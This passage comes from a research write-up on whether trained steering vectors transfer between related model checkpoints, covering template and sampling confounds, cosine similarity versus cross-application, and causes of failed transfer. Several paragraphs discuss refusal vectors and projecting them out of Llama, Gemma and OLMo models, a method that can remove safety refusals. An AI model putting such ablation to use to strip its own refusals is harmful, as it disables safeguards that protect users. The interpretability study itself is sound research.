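The Llama scores depend heavily on the template. For the results in the table, Sinii and colleagues ran the instruct model with the same plain-text template as the base model. When they trained and tested it with a chat template, the score for transfer from the base model fell from 0.74 to about -0.01, and the score in the other direction fell from 0.28 to about 0. The instruct model's accuracy without vectors was 3.3 under the plain template and 11.8 under the chat template. Some of the apparent transfer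 may therefore have come from the vectors helping the model handle an unfamiliar format.

Part of the gain may also be unrelated to reasoning. The team sampled answers with some randomness, which lowered the scores of untrained models. Without any vectors, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3 when sampling and 24.8 when it always chose the most probable token. Vectors from the base model raised its sampled score to 23.4, a smaller gain than removing the randomness gave. In another test on the same model, appending the word "To" to each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from a vector trained only at the last layer.

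Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and instruction tuning largely preserve the directions behind better mathematical performance. The table shows that trained vectors often remain useful in related models, but it includes no random or unrelated vectors for comparison. A vector that only made the model begin its answers better, or sample less erratically, could also transfer. Testing the transferred vectors with greedy decoding and a fixed opening word would better show whether anything specific to reasoning survives.

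### When cross-application is the fairer test

Applying one checkpoint's vector in the other is a better test than cosine similarity when the claim is about what a vector does and the two checkpoints roughly share coordinates. For instance, a researcher who wants to know whether a steering vector still works after an update should test it in the updated model. Cosine similarity can mislead whether it is high or low. Llama's base vector had a large effect in the SFT checkpoint despite a very low cosine, and the OLMo vectors had unequal effects despite high cosines.

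If a transferred vector produces a specific behaviour at a moderate strength, in coherent text, and random and unrelated vectors of the same length do not, this is strong evidence that the recipient still responds to the direction and that the relevant coordinates have largely stayed in place. A vector has thousands of coordinates, so one that had lost its meaning in the recipient would be very unlikely to produce this result. If only addition works, though, the recipient may no longer use the direction without intervention.

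Successful steering also doesn't mean that the donor's vector matches the native one. Nguyen and colleagues found that vectors pointing in quite different directions could have similar effects on chain-of-thought faithfulness. But when Sinii and colleagues trained additional vectors at right angles to an original one, none improved accuracy as much as the original.

A failed transfer has several possible causes, and telling them apart takes further measurements.

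| Possible cause | What to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strength | Effects across a range of matched lengths | The donor's vector works at a higher strength where random vectors still fail |
| Wrong token or layer | Transfer at several sites, each the same in both checkpoints | Transfer succeeds at some of them |
| Basis drift | Transfer of control concepts, such as truthfulness | The control vectors fail too |
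| Changed function | All of the above, plus the native vector | The controls and the native vector work, but the donor's vector fails at every site and strength |

Basis drift can make steering fail, since a donor's vector fails even in a checkpoint that behaves identically to the donor but has a rotated activation space. The choice of layer can matter as much. Sinii and colleagues added a vector at an early layer of a model and found that its effect at a much later layer was nearly perpendicular to the vector they had trained at that later layer. A vector from one layer may therefore have little effect at another, even in the checkpoint it came from.

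For the refusal vectors from base models, the failed projections can't be due to strength, and the success of the truthfulness vector makes general drift unlikely. In Llama-3.1, the different tokens remain a serious alternative to a change in function. In Gemma-2, where the sites matched, a change in function is the most plausible explanation, though the small difference in templates is the main remaining doubt.

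Similarity is the better measure when the claim is about the representation, such as how far training has turned a direction. Steering is less sensitive to such changes because its effects level off. In the invented recipient that refuses above 3, a donor vector with the native vector's length and a cosine of 0.8 to it would still produce a 96% refusal rate, compared with 99.9% for the native vector. This 37-degree rotation would be obvious from the cosine but would barely change the transfer score.

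Cosines can also be used to compare vectors when steering has little effect to measure. The base version of OLMo-2-1B hardly refuses, and projecting out its own refusal vector changes almost nothing, so a transfer score based on projection would have a denominator close to zero. The vector can still be compared with those from later checkpoints if it is reliable enough.

Testing every pair of checkpoints by steering takes more compute than comparing their vectors by cosine. Twenty checkpoints from one training run form 380 donor-recipient pairs, and each steering test requires generating text at several strengths. Cosines at every layer need only one pass over the prompts per checkpoint. It would make sense to compute cosines for all the checkpoints and steer only at those where the cosine or the model's behaviour changes sharply.
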